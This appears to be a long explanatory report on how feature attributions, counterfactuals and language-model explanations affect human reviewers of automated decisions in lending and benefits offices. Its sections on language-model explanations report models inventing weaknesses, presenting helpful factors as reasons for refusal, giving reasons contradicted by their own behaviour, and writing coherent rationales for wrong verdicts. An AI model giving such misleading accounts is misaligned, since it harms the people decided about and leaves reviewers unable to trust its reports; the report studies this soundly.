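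The sum covers every set S of inputs that does not contain i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the score when only the inputs in S have the applicant's values. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. With two inputs there are two such sets, and each gets a weight of one half.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one attribution of this additive kind meets three conditions. The contributions must add up to the difference between the score and the baseline. An absent input must get zero. If a change to the model leaves an input's effect the same or larger in every combination of the other inputs, its attribution must not fall. The proof takes v(S) as given, so someone must first decide what it means for an input to be absent. Most models cannot score a case with missing inputs, so the software has to fill in values for them.

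The number of sets doubles with each added input. Twenty inputs give more than a million sets, so software usually estimates the values from a sample, although a fast exact method exists for models made of decision trees.

### Different baselines, different drivers

If the lender compares the man with someone who has also just changed jobs, the baseline is 14 instead of 10. The debt now gets +26 and the new job gets 0, although neither the man nor the model has changed. Software often averages such comparisons over a group of reference applicants. If half of them have just changed jobs, the debt gets +22 and the new job gets +6.

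A different baseline can even turn a factor in the applicant's favour into one against him. For a weighted-sum model with independent inputs, Lundberg and Lee's formula gives each input an attribution equal to its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the reference group's average. If a risk score falls by one point for each £1,000 of income, an income of £30,000 gets −4 when the reference group earns £26,000 on average, and +6 when it earns £36,000.

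*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) measured how the choice of comparison group affects the reasons given for refusing credit, using simulated data. It compared each refused applicant first with a random selection of people who had narrowly passed, then with the narrow passes who most resembled that applicant. The leading reason for refusal differed between the two for 32% of applicants. Removing the model's errors, by replacing the fitted model with the true formula behind the simulated data, changed the leading reason for only about 7%, so the choice of comparison group had the larger effect in this simulation.

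Smaller technical choices also affect explanations. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that repeated runs with different background records can produce different explanations of the same case. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that sorting ages into bands can change age's attribution.

### Inputs that move together

Imagine a second lender, whose model adds 30 points for an unpaid debt. Its data also include a default marker, which appears on a file whenever there is an unpaid debt, but the model ignores the marker. Few applicants have either. There are two common ways to fill in an absent input:

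- The *marginal* method draws its value from the reference data without regard to the other inputs. Switching the marker on then changes nothing, so the debt gets about +30 and the marker gets 0.
- The *conditional* method draws a value that fits the inputs already known. A marker now implies a debt, so the marker alone raises the expected score by about 30, and the two inputs get about +15 each.

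The marginal result describes which inputs the model uses, and the conditional result describes which inputs carry information about its output. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two agree only when the inputs are independent. A reviewer who doesn't know which method produced the marker's "+15" can't tell whether the model uses the marker.

The marginal method makes the model score combinations of inputs that never occur, such as a default marker on a file with no debt. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that this can be misleading when inputs are strongly correlated. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of widely used SHAP software use the marginal method by default, which can make correlated inputs look more important than they are.

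Switching explanation methods does not remove the problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs carry much the same information, no ranking of them can be faithful to the model, stable and complete at once. One model may rely on the debt and another on the marker, yet both make the same decisions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models of different types and found that 76.8% of pairs that agreed on a prediction differed on at least one of the top three drivers. An office that replaces its model may therefore start giving people different reasons for the same decisions.

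### Local approximation with LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains one output by fitting a much simpler model around it. It needs the case and a way to get scores from the original model, and works in four steps:

1. Describe the case in simple yes-or-no terms, such as "has an unpaid debt" and "is new to the job".
2. Create variants by switching some of these off at random, and have the original model score each one.
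3. Give each variant a weight that shrinks with its distance from the real case.
4. Fit a weighted sum to the scores, using only a few inputs.

The reviewer sees a short list of inputs with the weights from that sum. In Ribeiro and colleagues' illustration, a doctor sees that a patient's sneezing and headache counted towards a prediction of flu and that the absence of fatigue counted against it.

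The man's application has only four variants. If the real case has a weight of 1, each variant with one input switched off has ½, and the variant with both off has ¼, LIME assigns +20.7 to the debt and +14.7 to the new job. These add up to 35.3 instead of 30, and the simple model puts the man's score at 38.2 instead of 40. Lundberg and Lee criticised LIME for this because its weights are chosen by judgement and generally do not produce Shapley values.

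The simple model can fit much worse if the original model's scores change abruptly near the case. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may then be no faithful explanation of this simple form. They suggest measuring the fit and showing it to the user.

LIME can still expose a badly built model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether messages were about Christianity or atheism, and it classified 94% of the held-out test messages correctly. The explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. Nobody would expect this pattern to hold outside the dataset, and the accuracy figure did not reveal the problem. A manager could find a fault like this by reading a few explanations before approving a new version of a model.

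SHAP and LIME are two of many attribution methods. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median correlation between two methods' rankings for the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Reason codes for refused applicants

US lenders were giving refused applicants reasons long before SHAP existed. The lender's scoring system compares the applicant with a reference group on each factor, picks the largest shortfalls and converts them into stock phrases. *Comment for 1002.9*, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rules, requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender scored. It advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. A lender need not explain how a factor counted, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short.

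The CFPB accepts various methods of choosing the reasons and describes two. One compares the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other with all applicants. In the invented example below, more points are better.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 (gap 10) | 32 (gap 12) |
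| Length of residence | 10 | 13 (gap 3) | 24 (gap 14) |
| Existing debt | 15 | 21 (gap 6) | 23 (gap 8) |

A notice with two reasons would list income and existing debt under the first method, and length of residence and income under the second. Both notices are acceptable, but neither the applicant nor an officer who reads the notice later can tell from it which comparison the lender made.

### Counterfactuals

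A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision, such as "approved if income were £2,000 higher". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed the method in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) to help people understand, contest or change a decision without having to understand the model. The software searches for the smallest change to the inputs in the applicant's case that would make the model produce the outcome the applicant wanted.

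Several different changes might each have reversed the decision. The man in the example would score 14 without the debt and 20 with a long-standing job, both below the lender's limit of 30. Either change would have been enough, although the SHAP value for the debt is 1.5 times that for the job. If the limit were 15, only removing the debt would have worked.

To find the smallest change, the software also needs a common scale for different features. The data don't determine how many months in a job are equivalent to £1,000 of debt. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, identify the choice of scale as one of several that the explanation hides.

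Barocas and colleagues also object that a counterfactual changes one thing and holds everything else fixed, which people usually can't do. Someone told to earn £2,000 more might move to a better-paid job, but that would reset their time in the job, so the model might reject their next application too. If they waited for a pay rise instead, their income and time in the job would both increase, and they might need less than £2,000 more. In their account, reason codes are meant to justify a decision by naming what counted most against the applicant, while counterfactuals are meant as advice about what to do next.

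### Explanations written by a language model

Since a figure such as +18 means little to most applicants, some systems use a language model to turn the attributions into prose. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) tested five language models on 400 unfavourable decisions about loans, promotions, remedial classes and law school places. For each decision, the model received a description of the data, the person's details next to typical values for successful applicants, the predicted probability, and the three inputs with the largest SHAP values. It then wrote an explanation addressed to the person.

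The most accurate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, correctly described 98.6% of the main inputs as counting for or against the person. GPT-4o mini did so for 71.2%. Across all five models, 86% of these errors presented an input that had helped the person as a reason for the refusal. Van den Bulck and colleagues call the general pattern a "plausible falsehood".

Such errors seem especially likely when the attributions do not appear to fit the decision. For a third of the students, all three main inputs counted in their favour. Two of the models invented weaknesses for these students, telling some who had never failed a class that they had struggled in the past. GPT-4o mini also sometimes altered the facts, telling employees who had outside job offers that they had received few.

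In the promotion data, the errors affected women more than men. One to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini described it as counting against them in 37 of 39 cases. More women than men had one to five years of experience, so the model correctly stated whether the most important input counted for or against the employee for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes, since the two most expensive models in the test were equally accurate across groups. A reviewer could also catch the mistakes by comparing the written explanation with the attributions, if the system displays both.

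That check is impossible when a language model makes the judgement and then explains it, because there are no separate attributions to compare. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that such explanations help predict what a model will do in other cases, but that some are highly misleading. In one traffic dilemma with equal numbers of people at risk, GPT-5.2 chose not to act and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the genders were swapped, it chose to swerve into the men, contrary to that principle.

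### Good reasons for a wrong verdict

A written rationale can also be clear, detailed and open to inspection while the judgement it supports is wrong. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, Sharma (2026) studied a system in which a conventional classifier scored money transfers and a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, investigated those with middling scores. The language model could look up the transaction, the classifier's score with its five largest SHAP attributions, the other accounts involved, and the most similar known fraudulent and honest transfers. It then gave a verdict with written reasons.

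On a test set of 30 fraudulent and 30 legitimate transactions, the classifier alone classified 43 correctly and the language model 39. The language model disagreed with the classifier eight times, correcting two errors and introducing six, and wrote a coherent rationale in all eight cases.

One of the six was a fraudulent withdrawal of 411,566.70 to an account with nine different senders. The classifier put the probability of fraud at 67.7%. The language model's rationale described that score as the strongest evidence and included the nine senders as a possible cause for suspicion. The language model still cleared the withdrawal, because the most similar legitimate case was closer than the most similar fraud. In all eight disagreements, it cleared a transaction to which the classifier had assigned a fraud probability above 50%, and its rationale cited the same kind of comparison.

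Six errors against two corrections could easily be due to chance, so the study does not establish that the language model was worse than the classifier. It also used simulated transactions, a single run and a model that is now old. But a few such cases are enough to show that a reviewer cannot infer a correct verdict from a coherent rationale. The record was still useful, because it let Sharma see which piece of evidence had decided the verdict and find the same mistake in the other cases.

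### A debt that belongs to someone else

Now suppose that the £3,000 debt on the man's credit file belongs to another person with the same name. Without it he would have scored 14, and the lender would have approved the loan. These are the explanations that a reviewer might see:

| Kind of explanation | What appears on the screen |
|---|---|
| SHAP | Unpaid debt +18, new job +12 |
| LIME | Unpaid debt +20.7, new job +14.7 |
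| Reason codes | Delinquent credit obligations; length of employment |
| Counterfactual | Approved if there were no unpaid debt |
| Written explanation | The main reason was an unpaid debt of £3,000, made more serious by a recent change of job. |

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately reflects how the model behaves for a particular input. By that standard, all five explanations are faithful, though LIME's is only approximate. The debt did drive the score, but the man has no such debt, and a reviewer could check every number in the table without finding that out. The evidence is in the case file, where the creditor's letter gives a different date of birth.

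At least the false entry is at the top of the list, so a reviewer who decides to check something will probably check it first. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a false entry could be left off the list. An applicant has a short credit history and uses a large share of the available credit. Neither factor has any effect alone, but together they raise a risk measure by 4. Late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit enquiries by 2.5. The Shapley method splits the 4 equally, giving the first two factors 2 each, so a notice with two reasons mentions only the late payments and the enquiries. If the record of credit use is wrong, correcting it would lower the measure by the full 4, more than correcting either of the factors mentioned, but a reviewer would have no reason from the notice to check it.

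An explanation also cannot include a relevant fact that the model never received. The benefits office's formula had no input marking the old employer's payment as final wages, so no attribution could have alerted an officer to that.

An attribution also doesn't measure cause and effect. Sarpong and Commey list published claims that raising an input by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution. No standard method supports that reading without strong further assumptions. In the man's case, the debt has an attribution of 18, but removing it lowers the score by 26. Neither figure shows whether real debts make people default on new loans. Wachter and colleagues write that a counterfactual describes only the model's beliefs, "which need not reflect reality".

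Someone can also make a model's attributions misleading to hide what the model relies on, according to research that Sarpong and Commey review.

Finally, all these methods take the lender's limit as given. If the limit were 50, the man would get his loan, and SHAP would still show +18 and +12. Whether 30 is a fair limit depends on how many good applicants it turns away and how much a refusal harms them compared with a default. A reviewer cannot learn either from the explanation of a single score.

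## What explanations do to reviewers' decisions

The same explanation can raise or lower the catch rate. An officer who sees that the March payroll total added 31 points to a score might open the payslip to check it, or might approve the refusal with more confidence because it now comes with a reason.

Research on explanations often merges three effects:

- *Understanding* means that the reviewer can predict what the model would do with another case.
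- *Agreement* means that the reviewer accepts more of the model's outputs, whether they are right or wrong.
- *Discernment* means that the reviewer gets better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

Understanding an algorithm's recommendation does not by itself change a reviewer's decision. Reviewers who become more inclined to agree with the algorithm override fewer correct recommendations but also catch fewer errors, while those who become more suspicious do more of both. Reviewers can catch more errors without overriding more correct recommendations only if they get better at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones.

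Average accuracy can hide the difference. In this invented example, the software makes 1,000 proposals and 100 of them are wrong.

| What officers see | Catch rate | False-override rate | Errors missed | Correct results spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 10% | 50 | 90 | 86.0% |
| An explanation that increases agreement | 30% | 4% | 70 | 36 | 89.4% |
| An explanation that improves discernment | 60% | 5% | 40 | 45 | 91.5% |

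The explanation that increases agreement raises accuracy by 3.4 points, although officers catch 20 fewer errors. The software alone would be slightly more accurate still, at 90%. The gain can also turn into a loss when errors have unequal costs. If all the proposals are refusals, and a wrongful refusal costs £1,000 and a wrongful payment £250, as before, the 20 extra missed errors cost £20,000, while the 54 avoided false overrides save only £13,500.

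Some experiments cannot detect this problem. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct, so there were no errors to catch and any increase in agreement looked like an improvement.

### Understanding a model and correcting it

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 participants, that tested the idea that people who know how a model works are better at noticing its mistakes.

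In the first study, 1,250 people estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. Most had help from a model that predicted each price as a weighted sum of its inputs. One version used two inputs (the number of bathrooms and the floor area), and the other used eight. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the predicted price. Both versions predicted the same prices for typical apartments, so any difference in behaviour for those apartments came from how the model was displayed.

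Participants who saw the two-input version of the model with its weights shown were best at guessing its predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than those who saw the eight-input version with hidden weights, even though participants would on average have done better by copying the model.

The researchers invented the last apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms, to produce a mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced the apartment far too high. Participants who could see that weight corrected the price less than those who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US median, gave the same result.

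Information overload seems to be the reason. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. At the benefits office, a similar note saying that two employers had paid the applicant in the same month would probably help an officer more than the formula's weights. The participants were laypeople who each saw only two odd apartments, so the size of the effect may not carry over to trained staff.

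An attribution can also be wrong about the model. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this reduces understanding. The researchers showed 200 people wavy curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. A peak or a valley on each curve determined its class, and a coloured band marked the stretch that mattered. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more. For some groups, the researchers shifted the band so that it covered only part of the right stretch.

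| Share of the band on the right stretch | AI's answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50%. The drop from 100% to 85% could be due to chance, but the drop to 70% could not. At 70%, no participant predicted more than 75% of the answers. Even with a fully correct band, some participants did very well while others scored close to 50%. Participants' ratings of the explanations tracked their scores only when the band was fully correct, so an office can't tell whether attributions work by asking officers if they find them clear.

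Baer and colleagues measured understanding alone. Their participants never had to accept or reject an answer, so the experiment gives no catch rate.

### When explanations increase agreement

Many early experiments reported that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in nearly all of them the software would have done better without the people. In one, people judging whether reviews were fake were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with the software's help. The software alone was right 87% of the time, so anything that made people follow it more often would have raised their score.

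Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and software were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The software was right on 84% of the reviews, so a bonus for scoring above 90% discouraged participants from simply copying it. One group saw the software's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or phrases in the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions.

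On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% when they saw the software's answer and its confidence, and 88% when the software also highlighted the words behind its answer. The difference between 89% and 88% was not significant, and results on the other two tasks were similar. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the software's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. Explanations written by a person did no better, which suggests that poor explanation methods were not the main problem.

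Book reviews were an exception, because explaining the software's answer improved accuracy by 5% when the software was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants could easily spot its mistakes on book reviews and so learned to be wary of it.

They also tried an explanation that, when the software was unsure, highlighted the best evidence for the opposite answer as well as for its own. The half of the reviews on which the software was less confident contained seven of its eight errors, so most errors came with this opposing evidence. Participants agreed with the software less often on those reviews, but their final answers were not significantly more accurate.

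An explanation can raise accuracy even when it is meaningless. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reanalysed an experiment on fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that LIME identified as important raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points. Highlighting random words, which gives no information about whether a review is fake, raised it by 7. Most of the gain probably came from people relying more on the software, which is enough to raise accuracy when the software is much better than they are.

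*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested clinicians in 13 US states using a model that made systematic errors. Each clinician read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone.

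Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4% over their unaided baseline with a standard model and its explanations, but fell by 11.3% with deliberately biased models, and explanations did not prevent the harm. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations exposed the bias by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The highlight shows what the model relied on, but the clinician still has to realise that bone density has nothing to do with pneumonia and that the prediction is therefore suspect.

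The 4.4% gain combines the effects of the prediction and the explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews a smaller study that added the prediction first and then the explanation. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. Nearly all the improvement came from the prediction, and the further increase with the map was not statistically significant.

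### The cost of checking

Reviewers may accept wrong outputs because checking an explanation takes too much effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) treat overreliance as a choice. A person can do the task alone, check the AI's answer using the explanation, or accept the answer unchecked. In their account, people weigh the effort against the benefit of being right, usually without being aware of it.

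Suppose an officer will spend up to 50 minutes on checks for each error found. A six-minute check is then worthwhile only if the proposal's chance of being wrong exceeds 6 ÷ 50, or 12%. If an explanation shortens the check to one minute, the threshold falls to 2%, and the officer checks many more proposals. If checking the explanation takes as long as checking the file, the threshold stays at 12%.

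Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this account in five studies with 731 people, who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI that sometimes made mistakes. Explanations reduced overreliance on harder tasks, because checking the explanation took much less work than solving the maze. As in earlier research, they did not reduce it on easy tasks. Overreliance fell further when explanations were easier to understand and when correct answers earned higher pay. In the last study, participants put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand and on those for harder tasks.

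This could explain several of the earlier disappointing results. Checking a written justification for an answer to a reading question takes about as much effort as answering the question. Likewise, checking a list of the AI's guesses for each ingredient in a meal takes about as much effort as estimating the meal's calories.

The maze results are good evidence that effort matters, but a maze is an unusually favourable case because anyone can follow a proposed route and see whether it reaches the exit. A reviewer can't check an attribution such as "+31 for the March payroll total" in the same way. Simplifying that display would make it quicker to read but wouldn't make the payroll figure easier to verify.

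Some researchers conclude that an explanation helps only if it lets people verify the recommendation. Guo and colleagues disagree, arguing that an explanation can also lead people to make better use of what they already know or can look up. For example, a warning that the formula often fails for people who have just changed jobs doesn't prove that it is wrong about a particular applicant, but it gives the officer a good reason to check the applicant's payslip.

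### Evidence, reasoning and verdicts

Besides a list of inputs, language models can give reviewers quotations from documents, reasoning based on them, a verdict and a confidence level. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested nine combinations of such help at Google DeepMind. Raters judged whether sentences written by an AI were factually accurate, with help from a second AI that could search the web.

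The checking AI correctly judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for an average unaided rater. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and unaided raters did better. Jain and colleagues therefore studied what kind of help worked on those 280, the ones selective review would send to a person.

| What raters saw | Raters' accuracy when the AI was right | Raters' accuracy when the AI was wrong |
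|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly below no help |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 84% | Significantly below no help |
| Two opposing cases, one for each verdict | No clear change | No clear change |

Quoted evidence was the only form of help that improved accuracy when the AI was right without reducing it when the AI was wrong. Verdicts with reasoning raised accuracy the most when the AI was right and lowered it the most when the AI was wrong. A verdict with a confidence level also caused overreliance, even without reasoning, but a verdict alone did not clearly do so.

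When raters with quoted evidence labeled the 280 doubtful sentences and the AI labeled the rest, 91.3% of all final labels were right, compared with 89.3% when the raters were unaided. Both figures use the majority vote of several raters on each doubtful sentence, which is more expensive than having one officer read each file.

Jain and colleagues point out that the evidence may have been sound even where the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it. Similarly, the software at the benefits office may retrieve the right payslip but add it up wrongly. If it retrieves the wrong person's payslip, quoting that payslip will not help the reviewer.

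The benefit also faded with practice. In a later round, the raters were right 82.7% of the time without help, and quoted evidence no longer made a significant difference on the doubtful sentences. The full output, with verdicts and confidence, now made them less accurate than they were without help. An aid that an office tests on new recruits may therefore be useless or harmful a year later.

This result may not apply to approval gates, because raters who saw only evidence did not know the AI's verdict, whereas an officer who approves or rejects a proposal has to see it at some point. The experiment does not show how well quoted evidence works next to a proposed refusal.

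*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that situation. The study's 208 participants saw eight claims, each with an AI's verdict, the AI's confidence and two evidence documents they could click to open. Half the verdicts were wrong. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and the rest saw neither. For each claim, participants could use the AI's verdict or ask for more research.

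| Explanation | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong | Opened every evidence document |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 36% | 83% |
| Of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |

The differences in how people used the verdicts could be due to chance. Explanations caused no measurable overreliance here, perhaps because the evidence was one click away. Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people followed links to outside sources only 10–28% of the time.

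The last column shows that people who had an explanation were much less likely to open all the evidence, presumably because they treated the explanation as a summary. This did no visible harm in a session of eight claims with many errors to find, but an officer who gets used to reading summaries could lose the habit of opening files, and would then miss whatever a summary left out. Participants also rated explanations of verdicts as more useful than a bare restatement of the verdict, although these explanations did not improve their decisions.

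Evidence can also persuade people for bad reasons. In a study by Warren and colleagues, who had removed the names of the sources, some participants trusted documents more because they contained statistics.

### Arguments for and against

Software can recommend one answer or set out the case for and against several. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues compared the two approaches in an experiment with 450 people, described in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026). Participants reported illegal posts on a simulated social network and had to choose which provision of German law each post broke. One group saw a single highlighted provision with a short rationale. Another saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none highlighted, and a third had no AI help.

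| Display | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Median time when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a rationale | 86.7% | 46.0% | 204 seconds |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% | 236 seconds |

Arguments on both sides had a 28-point advantage when the AI was wrong, which is far too large to be chance, and a 4.7-point disadvantage when it was right, which could be chance. If both differences are real, such arguments improve overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong in more than 4.7 ÷ (28.0 + 4.7), or about 14%, of cases. At an error rate of 2%, they would lower accuracy by about four points. They therefore suit a queue of doubtful cases better than a gate that every proposal must pass. For example, Jain and colleagues' AI was wrong on 39.5% of the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest.

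The advantage of seeing arguments on both sides was greatest when the AI suggested a plausible but wrong provision, and smaller when its suggestion was plainly irrelevant. People can reject an absurd suggestion without being shown an alternative. However, arguments on both sides did not improve the reasons participants wrote for their reports. When the suggested provision was overly broad, 92% of participants who saw both sides chose a severe measure against the post, compared with 81% of those who saw one suggestion, but this difference was not significant.

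This need not conflict with Jain and colleagues, whose raters gained nothing from two opposing cases, because the baselines differ. Those raters were compared with people who had no help, while the 28-point advantage is over people who saw a highlighted wrong answer. Arguments on both sides may simply remove the influence of a single recommendation, without telling reviewers anything they could not have worked out alone. Bansal's experiments also fit this reading, since participants who saw evidence for both answers agreed less often with doubtful predictions but did not become significantly more accurate.

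### How much an explanation could help at best

An office can estimate the possible benefit of an explanation before building one. Guo and colleagues do this by imagining a perfectly rational person who knows how every piece of information relates to the truth. With information V, that person's expected result is

R(V) = E[ maxₐ E( u(a, s) | V ) ]

where u(a, s) is the value of taking action a when the truth is s. The person chooses the best action for each possible V, and the outer average runs over all of them. R(∅) is the result of choosing one action for every case without looking at any file.

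Explanations such as SHAP values are calculated from the model's inputs and output. Guo and colleagues prove that they are worth nothing to a rational person who already has both, because they contain nothing new. Any benefit must come from helping real people to use information that they would otherwise overlook or misread. Three quantities then describe what an explanation can do and does:

- R(X) − R(∅), where X is everything in the file, is the most that reading the files could add.
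- R(X) − R(H), where H is the reviewer's own decision without the explanation, is how much of that the reviewer has not already used.
- The observed effect is the reviewers' average result with the explanation minus their average result without it.

In the invented example at the start of this section, approving everything is right 90% of the time. Suppose someone who read the files perfectly would be right 98% of the time, so reading them could add at most eight percentage points. Without an explanation, officers override 140 proposals and are right about only 50 of them. A rational person who knew only the officers' decisions would ignore the overrides and still be right 90% of the time, so all eight points are still left to gain.

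The explanation that increases agreement has an observed effect of 3.4 of those eight points, taking officers from 86.0% to 89.4%. They would have reached 90% by approving everything without reading the files. The explanation that improves discernment takes them to 91.5%, which they can reach only by using something in the files.

Guo and colleagues applied their method to Bansal's review experiments. The explanations added almost no useful information beyond what people's own decisions already reflected, and their observed effects ranged from −2 to +1 percentage points. A pilot without explanations could have predicted this result. In another example, based on hospital records, a rational person could learn more about whether a disease was present from the most similar past patients than from LIME or SHAP values. The human decisions in that example came from a rule applied to radiology reports,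 so it provides little evidence about how doctors would use either.

The method needs reliable records of the truth and of everything that reviewers can see. If the officer can phone a former employer and the data leave out what the officer learns, R(X) will be too low.

### The 2026 meta-analysis

According to Guo and colleagues, the 2024 meta-analysis of 370 results found no significant improvement from explanations. But the October 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that the gain from working with a generative AI, compared with working alone, was larger in experiments where the AI explained itself (p = 0.002).

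The analysis measures how well people do a task, not what they do when the AI is wrong, so it does not show that explanations help people catch errors. If the AI is better than the people at the task, an explanation that makes them agree with the AI more often will improve their performance. Vaccaro and colleagues found larger gains over people alone where the AI was the stronger of the two.

This result comes from comparing different experiments, as does the analysis's result on splitting tasks between people and AI, and Vaccaro and colleagues describe it as exploratory. They tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests. Smaller experiments also tended to report larger gains over people alone, which can be a sign that disappointing results went unpublished, although a second test found no missing experiments.

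The result may still reflect a real benefit. Unlike a bar chart of SHAP values, a language model's explanation can include quotations, calculations or intermediate steps that a person can use directly. Experiments by Jain and colleagues suggest that quotations are the most promising part for catching errors, and that the verdict and its reasoning are the most dangerous.

### What to show the benefits officer

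In the case of the woman with two payroll entries in March, the most useful display would show the officer the entries themselves, with each employer's name, the payment dates and a link to the final payslip. With a note that her former job ended that month, the officer would see why the entries matter. The officer could check them in seconds and might find that the refusal is wrong.

A feature attribution can support this if the officer can click on "March payroll total" and see the underlying records. Without that link, it mainly persuades, because it gives the officer a reason for the score but no way to test it. A fluent paragraph explaining why her income is too high is even riskier, because it would repeat the formula's mistake while sounding as if someone who had read the file wrote it.

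Even good evidence can mislead an officer when the software that recommends the decision also selects the evidence. If the software overlooks the final payslip, the officer will see two genuine payroll entries that appear to confirm the refusal. The officer therefore still needs access to the whole file.

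## Review procedures that catch more errors, and how to measure them

An officer with access to the whole file may still approve a proposal without opening the file. Some procedures are meant to prevent this by changing what the officer has to do, such as making a judgement before seeing the proposal. They all take time or money, and the evidence for them is uneven.

### Judging before seeing the output

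In one review procedure, an officer at a benefits office reads a claimant's documents and records "pay" or "refuse" before seeing the software's score of 74 and proposed refusal. The officer can then keep or change the first answer. Researchers call this kind of step a *cognitive forcing function* because it makes people think instead of quickly accepting the software's proposal.

In the often-cited *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time suggested an ingredient. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to give their own answer before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table covers the meals on which the AI was wrong.

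| Display | Followed the wrong suggestion | Chose the right ingredient | Chose another wrong ingredient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown at once | 64% | 8% | 27% |
| Suggestion after an obstacle | 48% | 27% | 26% |

People who had no AI chose the right ingredient for 49% of the meals where the AI was wrong, so the obstacles recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to its wrong advice. Over all meals, accuracy was 57% with an obstacle and 56% without. Since the obstacles added 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong, they must have lowered accuracy by roughly five points on the rest. If both effects are real, an obstacle improves overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong in more than about a fifth of cases.

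The three obstacles did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait. Participants found the interfaces with obstacles more complex, and those who said they enjoyed demanding thinking gained the most.

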